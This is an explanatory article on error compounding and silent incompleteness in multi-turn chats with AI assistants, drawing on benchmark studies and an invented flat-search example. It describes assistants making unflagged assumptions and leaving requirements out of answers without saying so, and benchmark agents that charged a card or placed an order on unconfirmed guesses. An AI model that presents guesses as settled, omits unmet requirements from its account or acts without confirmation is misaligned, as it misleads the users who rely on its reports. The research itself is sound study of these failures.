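# Error compounding and silent incompleteness in conversations with AI assistants

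## What a conversation is to an AI assistant, and the two failures

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers written requests using a large language model, a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. People usually follow their first request with details, corrections or requests for changes. The result is a multi-turn conversation, in which each message from the user or the assistant counts as one turn. Two kinds of failure in such conversations are hard for the user to see. *Error compounding* occurs when a mistake in one turn makes later turns more likely to be wrong. *Silent incompleteness* occurs when an answer, or a whole conversation, ends with something missing or unresolved that the assistant does not mention. Knowing what a model receives when a user sends a message helps explain how both failures happen.

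### From messages to a reply

By default, the model keeps no memory of a chat between requests. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the developer's program resends the earlier messages, including the model's own replies, with the new message at the end. Anthropic tells developers to do the same with Claude. Anthropic also lets them insert assistant messages that Claude never wrote, and Claude continues from those as it would from its own. A beta feature from Anthropic stores the history on its servers for a few minutes so that the program doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier messages remain part of the conversation.

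The text that the model reads before each reply is its *context*. Software joins the messages into one text using a chat template, a pattern of markers that show where each party's messages begin. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes this step for a question-answering system and notes that the Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families each have their own template. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there, a word or part of a word at a time. Context has a maximum length, so when a history grows too long, the question-answering system removes the oldest exchanges but keeps the developer's standing instructions. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes summaries and external memory as alternatives. A requirement from early in a very long chat can therefore drop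 out of the context, but the failures described here can occur without such a loss, in chats of half a dozen messages.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) puts the arrangement into symbols. At turn $t$ the context is

$$C_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_t),$$

where each $u$ is a user message and each $a$ an assistant message, and the next reply is a random draw from the probabilities that the model assigns given $C_t$. The user's messages and the assistant's messages enter on the same footing.

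This is why a past guess and a user's stated fact appear together in the context. A marker shows which party wrote a sentence, but not where its content came from. If an assistant writes "since you will be driving", the text doesn't record whether the user ever mentioned a car. *Agentic Context Management* describes each assistant message as carrying an interpretation of the task at that moment. Later messages from the user may contradict that interpretation, but the old message stays in the context. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suggest that the models mix up the user's requirements with the content of their own earlier replies. They offer this as an explanation for why longer replies went with poorer results, but they did not observe the mix-up directly.

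In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) describe a real chat log in which a user asked for code that groups data with UMAP, a method for mapping complex data onto a few dimensions. Three turns later, the user asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. With the earlier answer in its context, the model copied a distance measure from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it caused a bug. With that answer removed, the model wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call the general pattern *context pollution*. We can't tell from one hand-picked example how common this is.

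The assistant's earlier replies are also useful context. When a user writes "sharpen sentence 2", the model needs access to the draft it wrote. Huang and colleagues had a language model sort user turns in real chats and found that 36.4% made sense on their own. The rest referred to something earlier, though often only to the latest exchange or the user's own words.

### Why requests arrive incomplete

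An *underspecified request* leaves out information needed to answer it correctly. People make such requests of each other too, for decent reasons.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain the habit by a principle of least collaborative effort, which says that people in a conversation try to minimize the work they do together rather than the work each does alone. A speaker in a hurry can often save effort overall by starting with a rough phrase and letting the listener help complete it. People also give long information in installments. In one of Clark and Brennan's transcripts, a caller gives the address "forty-nine Skipton Place", the other party repeats it as "forty-one", and the postal district comes only after the caller corrects the number. Installments work well there because the listener responds to each one before the next comes.

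People also leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) discusses people who handle a legal case without a lawyer and may omit a fact from their question because they don't know the legal outcome depends on it. Other facts go unsaid because they seem too obvious. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to a defence ministry, without specifying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The difference is obvious to the head of state, but the assistant picks the more serious interpretation, and nothing in the exchange shows that it made a choice.

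Even people who have the complete request in front of them tend to shorten it. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment in which annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat window. The annotators passed on all of it only 34% of the time.

### Grounding

Clark and Brennan study how two people establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on, which they call *grounding*. In their opening example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he confirms, and she says no. On their account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. A contribution to a conversation thus has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Both people aim for understanding "to a criterion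 sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfect understanding.

According to Clark and Brennan, people in conversation look for positive signs that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", steady attention or a fitting next turn, rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. An answer that suits the question normally shows that the listener understood it. But a language model produces fitting, fluent answers whether or not it has the information it needs, so a user can mistake a guess for evidence of understanding. The user also can't see the puzzled look or hesitation that might have revealed the guess. Unlike speech, though, a chat leaves a written record that the user can reread.

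Clark and Brennan also observe that "faults tend to snowball", which is why speakers hurry to repair them. Abbaschian cites research finding that someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes in ordinary talk. He also cites a 2016 experiment in which people were less likely to start one when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. The experiment predates today's assistants, so it is weak evidence about their users, but it fits the worry that mistakes in these conversations go uncorrected.

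### A search for a flat

In an invented conversation, Maya is about to start work at a hospital and pastes a dozen rental listings into the chat. In her first message, she asks for help choosing one and says that the rent must be at most £1,400 a month and the journey to the hospital at most 30 minutes. She has no car but does not think to mention it.

The assistant replies with five flats and a driving time for each, but doesn't label the times as driving times. It adds that a flat in Mill Lane has "easy parking for your commute". The assistant has made a *silent assumption* that Maya will drive to work. A silent assumption is a guess about missing information that the assistant treats as settled without telling the user. Maya skims past the remark about parking and gives her third requirement, that the landlord must accept her dog. The assistant removes two flats whose listings forbid pets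 and sorts the other three, putting those with a parking space first. Maya asks which one she should take. The assistant recommends Mill Lane, which costs £1,350 a month, is 25 minutes from the hospital and has its own parking space, and offers to draft a message to the letting agent.

The journey takes 55 minutes by bus. The guess about the car is an example of error compounding because it produced the wrong travel times in the first reply, then the wrong order in the second and the wrong choice in the third. If the assistant had asked how Maya travels, Mill Lane would never have reached the shortlist.

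The assistant's handling of the dog is an example of the other failure, silent incompleteness. The Mill Lane listing doesn't mention pets, so the flat stayed on the shortlist. The final recommendation covers rent, travel and parking (which Maya never asked for) but leaves out the dog. She may well conclude that the assistant checked whether the dog is allowed.

Either failure can occur alone. Suppose Maya had put everything, including the bus, into a single message, and the assistant had recommended a flat for £1,300, 20 minutes away by bus, without mentioning dogs. The answer would be silently incomplete without any earlier mistake. Or suppose one listing gives the rent as £310 a week, and the assistant multiplies by four to get £1,240 a month. The correct figure is £1,343, because a year has 52 weeks, not 48. In its next reply the assistant ranks this flat as the cheapest, ahead of one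 at £1,290, and in the last it recommends the flat for that reason. The flat meets all three requirements and the recommendation addresses each of them, so nothing is missing, but the arithmetic error has led to the wrong choice.

Compounding can also cause silent incompleteness, as Maya's journey to work shows. Her first message did not say how she would travel in those 30 minutes. Once the assistant had treated driving as settled, the context contained a figure of 25 minutes and no sign that the means of transport was still an open question. The travel requirement therefore looked satisfied, and the assistant recommended a flat without checking the bus journey or mentioning that it hadn't.

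Whether the guess about the car also pushed out the dog is harder to decide. Parking may have taken the dog's place in the comparison, or the assistant might have dropped the dog anyway. Two mistakes in one conversation do not amount to compounding unless the earlier one raises the chance of the later one; a model that knows little about a city will make one mistake after another about it with no link between them. To find out, one would generate the last reply many times with the earlier assistant messages in the context, and many times without them. *Agentic Context Management* states the general claim in this form:

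$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t),$$

where $U_t$ stands for all the user's messages so far and $A_{t-1}$ for all the assistant's. In words, the model is less likely to answer correctly with its own earlier replies in view than without them. The inequality concerns an average over many tasks and fails where the next step depends on something that only the assistant wrote, such as a draft. Why an early error persists after the user has supplied better information is a question of its own.

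### What counts as silent

Researchers use the phrase "error compounding"; Li and colleagues list it among the features that distinguish multi-turn interaction from single questions. "Silent incompleteness" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, though researchers do have terms for missing content. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which deals with answers to scholarly questions, includes omissions that left a response plausible but unusable in practice. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts it as an omission when a model reports "antibiotic given" although the record specifies the drug and the dose. These definitions cover what is missing from the answer but not whether the reader finds out, which is what matters for Maya.

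The nearest published categories come from *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how AI agents (assistants that also carry out tasks) behave when information is missing. Its categories include agents that ask, agents that proceed on assumptions they flag, agents that proceed on assumptions they don't flag, and agents that leave out part of the request without asking or explaining. But the scheme applies only to the first response to the first important gap, so it would miss a requirement that the assistant handles properly in its second reply and drops in its last.

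Silent incompleteness also differs from three more familiar outcomes. If the assistant had written "Mill Lane accepts dogs" when the landlord did not, Maya could have checked that false statement and refuted it. The recommendation she received may contain no false sentence about dogs. It misleads because readers expect an answer to include what they need, an expectation that the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of Quantity, so they take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. After a refusal ("I can't recommend a flat without knowing more"), she knows that she has no answer. With an admitted gap ("the listing doesn't say whether dogs are allowed, so ask the agent first"), the answer is just as incomplete, but she knows what to do next.

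Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. *EA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work from imperfect instructions, includes a shopping task in which the agent had to pay with the card the user had designated. The model HY4 charged a card that it described as "the designated Discover card" without asking for confirmation, and the run failed the payment check. HY4 had presented an unconfirmed choice as a fact, much as Maya's assistant did with the car. In another task, the right purchase of camping gear depended on whether to count supplies that a friend, Sam, had promised. GPT-5.5 ordered four sleeping pads without asking. Its reply disclosed the assumption ("Sam's conditional pad pledge was not counted"), but the user could read this only after the agent had placed the order.

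## How much accuracy is lost across turns

Maya's conversation alone can't show whether her assistant would have chosen a better flat if she had put everything into one message. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same task twice, once whole and once in pieces, and comparing the answers. Laban and Hayashi built a test of this kind that several later studies reuse. They released it in May 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It turns a complete task into a *sharded conversation*, in which the user reveals the task piece by piece over several turns.

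### The same task, whole and in pieces

One of the tasks is a school maths problem about how long a boy called Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

A language model first splits the problem into segments that each hold one piece of information, and rewords them as remarks a person might type. The snowball problem becomes five of these *shards*. The first shard always gives the goal, which here is to find how long Jay will take to get ready for his snowball fight. The other four give his opponent (his sister), the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. To check that no information is missing, Laban and Hayashi run three versions ten times each: the original problem, the shards joined in order, and the shards joined in shuffled order. They reject the problem if either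 joined version scores below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers also read every problem they kept.

A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits best, so if the assistant asks whether any snowballs melt, the next message can answer that. The assistant isn't told that more information is coming. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini also checks whether the assistant has attempted an answer and, if so, extracts it for scoring. An assistant that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will probably give 3 hours, which is wrong. The simulated user then mentions the melting, and the assistant can try again. The conversation ends when the assistant answers correctly or the shards run out, and the assistant gets the score of its best attempt.

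Laban and Hayashi compare three main conditions: the model receives the original instruction in one message (*full*), the shards in one message as a bulleted list (*concatenated*), or the shards over several turns (*sharded*). If concatenated scores were lower than full scores, that would show that the rewording had made the task harder. A gap between concatenated and sharded scores can't come from the rewording, because both conditions use the same shards.

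That second gap still combines two effects. In a sharded conversation, the model receives information late, and its own earlier replies come between the pieces. The test therefore measures the total loss in accuracy from spreading a task over several turns, and error compounding causes only part of that loss.

### Average, aptitude and unreliability

Because each reply is a random draw, the same conversation can end well on one run and badly on the next. Laban and Hayashi therefore run each task ten times in each condition and score every run from 0 to 100. From the $N$ scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ they calculate

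$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Average performance, $\bar{P}$, is the mean score. Aptitude, $A$, is the score on a good run, and unreliability, $U$, is the difference in score between a good run and a bad one. The researchers calculate all three for each task and then average over tasks.

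Suppose one model scores between 58 and 62 on each of ten runs, while another scores 100 on six runs and 0 on four. Both can average 60, but the unreliability is at most 4 points for the steady model and 100 for the erratic one. The steady model always gives a mediocre answer, while the erratic one gives four people in ten a useless answer, and they have no way of knowing that another try would probably have worked.

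These measures are coarse on pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six kinds in the experiment. Two failures in ten runs are enough to put unreliability at 100, and two successes are enough to put aptitude at 100. Aptitude can therefore stay high even if the model succeeds only occasionally.

### Results for the models of 2024 and 2025

Laban and Hayashi used about 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarizing sets of documents. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, three Llama models, OLMo 2, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Command A.

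Every model scored lower in sharded conversations than with the full instruction, losing an average of 39% of its original score. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on databases. The paper's introduction also describes a drop from 90% to 65%, which is a relative fall of only 28%, but the results for the individual models average out at 39%.

Scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95% of the full scores, so the rewording explains little of the fall. The 95% is partly a result of selection, since the researchers had already removed problems that scored badly when their shards were joined. The condition is still a useful control, because models could solve the remaining problems from the shards.

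Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad sharded runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average. With the full instruction, the more able models were also more reliable, but in sharded conversations all the models were about equally unreliable. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, lost about as much accuracy as the others.

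Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, did not help much either. When Laban and Hayashi lowered it from 1 to 0 for GPT-4o, unreliability with the full instruction fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In sharded conversations it was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0.

Laban and Hayashi split 31 of the more complex tasks into two to eight shards and gave each version to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. Most of the rise came with the first split, but unreliability kept rising after that, so their conclusion that the number of shards matters little once there is more than one seems a bit strong for GPT-4o. These tasks all had enough detail for eight shards, compared with three to five for the usual task, so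 even the two-shard versions put a lot into each message. A simple request split across two messages might lose less.

Laban and Hayashi also tested translation, and found no loss when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a German document two sentences at a time. A new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. Flat-hunting is more like the snowball problem, since one new requirement can overturn the ranking.

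All 15 models are now old. People were using them in 2024 and early 2025, and current assistants may lose more or less accuracy across turns.

### Retests on newer models

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 24 September 2026) tested eight models on 414 of the tasks that Laban and Hayashi had split, covering maths, code, databases and tool calls. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024 and was also in the original experiment.

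Accuracy averaged 91.73% when the whole task came in one message and 55.43% when the same task came over several turns, a loss of 36.30 percentage points. That is a relative drop of about 40%, almost exactly the drop measured the year before. The match is partly coincidence, because Chen and colleagues score only the final reply, whereas the older test credits the best attempt, and the two sets of models differ in size and strength.

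Their main interest is what happens when the user discusses a requirement or proposes to change it. In one task a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, so the answer is $300. After the user has mentioned the 4 bags, the conversation can continue in one of four ways:

- The user gives the remaining details, with no interruption (55.43% accuracy over all tasks).
- The user first asks two neutral questions, such as why the number of bags matters (51.00%).
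- The user proposes 2 bags instead and then accepts the change, which makes the answer $150 (49.88%).
- The user proposes 2 bags and then rejects the change, which leaves the answer at $300 (47.37%).

Neutral discussion lowers accuracy by a further 4.43 points, although it doesn't change the task. Rejecting a proposal lowers accuracy by 8.06 points relative to the uninterrupted conversation, more than the 5.55 points for accepting one, even though a user who rejects a proposal still wants the original task done. The changed tasks are not much harder in themselves, since models scored 90.85% on them when given the new version in a single message.

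Some of the loss occurs even within a single message. When Chen and colleagues put the original task, the proposal and the rejection into one message, accuracy was 84.21%, about 7.5 points below the plain version. Accuracy fell further with longer discussion. In four of the models, it dropped by 8.13 points after four rounds of neutral questions and by 20.77 points after four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change.

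The losses vary widely by kind of task. Spreading a coding task over several turns lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy only from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 98% to 95%. Both stayed at 85% or above in all four kinds of coding conversation. This is an improvement on GPT-4.1, which dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on similar tasks, but it doesn't extend to every new model or to other kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct code in 88% of uninterrupted conversations but only 58% of those with neutral questions. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% to 43% on database tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 98% to 56% on maths.

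The database result deserves some suspicion. Five of the eight models, ranging from the small Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, scored either 42% or 43% on databases in uninterrupted conversations. Perhaps all five fail the same tasks, or perhaps something in the test limits their scores. A concatenated condition might help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. Older models did well on the same database shards when they came in one message.

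Other retests suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested nine models in conversations with six changes: two new details, two corrections and two switches to a related task. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, correct that to Brooklyn, mention being vegan and then ask to book a table. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, the conversation contains everything needed by the last turn, and only the final result is scored. The losses were often much smaller. The scores below are for one OpenAI model from each study, with the single-message score first and the multi-turn score second.

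| Kind of task | Laban and Hayashi: GPT-4.1 | Tack and colleagues: GPT 5.5 | Chen and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 91.7 → 70.7 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 95.2 → 76.7 |
| Code | 96.6 → 72.6 | 86.0 → 80.0 | 96.0 → 93.0 |
| Databases | 93.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 94.4 → 43.0 |

The loss on school maths has barely changed, from 21 points in the oldest study to about 18 in both newer ones, and all three draw on the same collection of problems. The loss on code is smaller in both newer studies, even though Tack and colleagues use repairs to real software rather than short functions. On databases, the two 2026 studies report very different losses (9 points and 51), so neither figure is a reliable guide to the loss in general. Their different collections of queries may explain some of the gap.

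Tack and colleagues found that GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to 0% on software repairs. They allowed 100 tool calls per turn, and several models, including GPT 5.1, used these up before finishing, mostly on looking through files. A zero for that reason means the model didn't finish within the limit, not that it wrote a wrong repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on the same repairs, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none.

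Two other papers return to the original sharded test. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and that the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 also did badly. In Tack and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5.2 lost only 16 points each on maths and databases. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports training five models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, on their own single-message answers, and describes the gap as largely closeable. If so, training can remove much of the loss, which is then not a fixed limit on what the models can do.

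*Found in Conversation* also points out that the original test has only about 100 tasks of each kind. With one run per task, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, chance alone can move one model's score on one kind of task by nearly 10 points in either direction. The large falls are well beyond that range, but a three-point difference for one model on code could be due to chance.

A newer benchmark, *TurnFlow* (2026), tests nine recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reveals hidden requirements. It describes models that give helpful individual replies but fail to combine all the requirements in the final decision. Maya's assistant did the same when it recommended Mill Lane without considering the dog again.

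### Does the simulation exaggerate?

Laban and Hayashi believe their results probably understate the problem in real conversations. Some features of the test do lower their estimate, but others raise it.

Two features of the experiment make the measured loss too small. First, the simulated user has supplied everything the task needs by the end of a sharded conversation, but a real user may not. Somebody with Jay's problem might never think to mention the melting, just as Maya never mentioned that she had no car, and then even a model that tracks every message perfectly will get the answer wrong. Second, the model can make an attempt at every turn of a sharded conversation and is scored on its best one, while in the full condition it has only one try.

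The measured loss in accuracy is probably too large because the tasks are split so finely. The researchers deliberately cut each task into as many pieces as they can, and the simulated user reveals at most one per turn. Few people would send a separate message just to say that Jay's opponent is his sister. Earlier work that Laban and Hayashi cite found that slightly incomplete requests are as common as severely incomplete ones in public chat logs. The two-shard experiment partly addresses this objection, but it covers only two models from 2024 and unusually detailed tasks.

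The choice of tasks has a similar effect. The researchers left out instructions too simple to split into at least three pieces and chose tasks in which each detail can change the whole answer. Many real chats are more like the translation task, where no accuracy was lost. The tests also cover only English text and leave out creative writing.

The simulated user can bias the result either way. It keeps supplying details whatever the assistant answers, whereas a person who knows that snowballs melt might object to "3 hours" immediately, which might rescue the conversation. But people also misunderstand technical terms, ask for things that can't be done and give up in frustration, and the simulated user does none of this. Outright errors in the simulation matter less. Laban and Hayashi inspected 200 conversations and found that such errors had disadvantaged the assistant in fewer than 2% of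 them. Chen and colleagues checked 2,317 simulated messages meant to pass on task details and found that 98.6% did so properly.

Nobody has measured how large each of these biases is, so the claim that the test understates the real loss is a guess. There is better evidence that models often fail when a task's details arrive over several messages, even though they can solve the same task from one message. This remains true of models from 2026, with code as a partial exception.

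### Damage from repeated editing

People also ask assistants to edit the same document repeatedly. An error can then carry over in the file, even if every request starts a new chat. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Their method doesn't need a correct answer to compare with. A model makes an edit and then, in a separate session, reverses it. For example, it splits a charity's accounts into one file per category of expense and then merges the files back into a single list by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original document. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, while changing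 it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had damaged about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. The average damage across all 19 models, some of them much older, was about 50%. Models did best on Python code, as they did on code in the conversation tests, and 17 of the 19 preserved it essentially intact.

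High accuracy after the first few edits did not guarantee high accuracy later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had both preserved about 91% after two edits, but after 20 they were at 48% and 64%. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the damage to sudden drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had such a drop within two edits and 38% within 20. A user who checks the first couple of edits carefully and finds nothing wrong could easily stop checking too soon. In the stronger models, most of the damage was content that was still present but wrong, which is harder to spot than a missing section.

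Four GPT models ended about 6 points lower on average when they had tools to read files, write them and run code than when they had none, though Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and a better one might help more. Losses were greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 had preserved 91% of the shortest documents and 60% of the longest, which were ten times as long.

The scores suggest that errors pile up because nobody removes them, not because one error makes the next more likely. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% in its first round trip. If it had preserved the same share of what was left each time, it would have finished at about 56%, but it finished at 71.5%. When Laban and colleagues continued to 100 edits, GPT 5.4 fell below 60%, but the later edits did less damage than the earlier ones. The later edits repeated earlier ones, so they may have been less harmful than new requests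 would be. The design could also overstate the damage in ordinary work, since half of the edits exist only to undo the previous one, and a mistake made while undoing counts as much as any other.

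## Why an early error persists and grows

The wrong travel times in Maya's first reply led to a bad recommendation because they stayed in the conversation. An early error can also make new mistakes more likely. Simple arithmetic helps separate these two effects.

### Error rates and recovery

Suppose that an assistant makes a mistake in any turn with probability $e$, regardless of what happened before. The chance of at least one mistake in $n$ turns is then

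$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

An assistant that makes an error in 2% of turns would make at least one error in about 33% of its 20-turn conversations.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the task, the model completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Its success rate falls to $s$ after about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. A model with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 99%, the length rises to about 69 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step can double the length of task a model can manage.

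Both calculations treat a mistake as permanent. In practice, Maya might object to the remark about parking, or the assistant might notice that she never mentioned a car. Let $r$ be the probability that a conversation that has gone wrong gets back on track in the next turn. If every conversation starts out correct, the share that are correct after $n$ turns is

$$\frac{r}{r+e}+\frac{e}{r+e}(1-r-e)^n.$$

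The first term is the level at which new errors and recoveries balance. The second shrinks as the conversation gets longer. With $e$ at 2%, the results are:

| Chance of recovery per turn | Correct after 20 turns | Correct in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 5% | 78% | 71% |
| 10% | 85% | 83% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% |

Halving the error rate would leave 82% of conversations correct after 20 turns, and even a 5% chance of recovery helps almost as much.

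These figures are only an illustration, because the error and recovery rates are invented. It is also unrealistic to assume that the rates stay constant. A model has the least information about a task at the start, so its guesses probably cluster in the first reply or two. At a steady error rate of 2%, splitting a task across two messages should reduce reliability very little, but Laban and Hayashi found that GPT-4o became far less reliable with the first split. Recovery probably gets harder as more work comes to depend on the error. After one reply, Maya's assistant only had to recalculate five travel times, but after three it would have had to redo the shortlist, the order and the recommendation.

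The formula also keeps $e$ the same after an error, so although a conversation that has gone wrong can stay wrong, the first mistake never causes a second one. Researchers can test whether this is true of language models.

### Early answers and what they leave behind

Laban and Hayashi found that answering too early was one of the habits that went with failure in their sharded conversations with the 15 models from 2024 and 2025. They grouped coding and maths conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The mean score rose steadily from 30.9 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation to 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Every model scored higher in the last group than in the first, though some did best in between, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 66.4 in the fourth fifth and 50.2 in the last. In the other four kinds of task, models nearly always attempted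 an answer straight away, so there was little variation to study.

The researchers attribute this to guesses in the premature answer, which then conflict with what the user says later. That fits Maya's shortlist, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control when the models answered. The tasks on which models answered early may have been harder anyway.

The scoring may also exaggerate the difference. Because a correct answer ends the conversation, a successful first attempt always comes in the final turn. If Laban and Hayashi measured timing against the actual length of the conversation, as their description suggests, these would all count as late attempts.

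Once a model has given an answer, it tends to build on that answer. In the code, database and summary tasks, each new attempt was longer on average than the one before. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than when the same tasks were given in one message. Some growth within a conversation is natural, since each message adds a requirement. But the full set of requirements is the same whether it arrives in one message or several, so the extra length suggests that parts of earlier attempts remain.

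Even correct answers were longer after a sharded conversation. Correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 after a single message, and correct database queries averaged 129, compared with 113. The tasks that models still solve over several turns are presumably the easier ones, which should make those answers shorter if anything. Models also mostly kept summaries within the 300-word limit when the request came in one message, but often exceeded it over several turns.

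Longer replies went with lower scores even when the model and the task were the same. For each model and task, Laban and Hayashi ranked the ten runs by average reply length. In coding, the two runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and the two with the longest averaged 42.5. For databases, the averages were 43.8 and 31.3. Tool calls were the one exception, where the runs with the shortest replies scored lower than those with the longest.

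Comparing runs of the same task rules out the explanation that hard tasks need long replies, but it doesn't show whether the long replies or the errors come first. Long replies may bring in more guesses, but a conversation that has already gone wrong may also produce longer replies.

Models also neglect the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplies two documents per turn and the model updates a summary that cites them. After two turns, models cited both pairs about equally. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest pair and only 8% each to the pairs from the second and third turns. An even split would give each pair 12.5%. There is better evidence here that a document's turn affects how often it is cited, because Laban and Hayashi assigned the documents to turns at random, so their content is unlikely to explain the pattern. More capable models generally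 showed the pattern less.

This experiment measured citations to documents, and a short requirement may not fade from use in the same way. The effect may therefore not explain the missing requirement in Maya's case, even though she mentioned her dog in the second of three messages.

### Planting errors in the history

To show that earlier errors cause later ones, an experimenter has to change the conversation history and keep everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task in which the model sees a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the word is worth −12, the model should reply with 28.

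A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. If the model had mistakenly written 45 instead of 40 and the next change was −12, 33 would count as correct. The score therefore measures only new mistakes, not those carried over from earlier turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of model size, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

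Both the length of the history and the errors in it contribute to that fall. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Because the number of turns was the same each time, the errors must be responsible for the additional fall.

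Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises because language models learn in training to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Larger models were no less prone to the effect.

Models that reason before they answer did not make more mistakes after reading planted errors. This seems to conflict with the sharded conversations, in which reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the others. The difference may be that the running-total task gives the model everything it needs in every turn, so it can work out the right update by reasoning. Reasoning may prevent new mistakes in such a task, but not an early wrong guess about missing information. Maya's first message, for example, gave the model no way to work out that she has no car.

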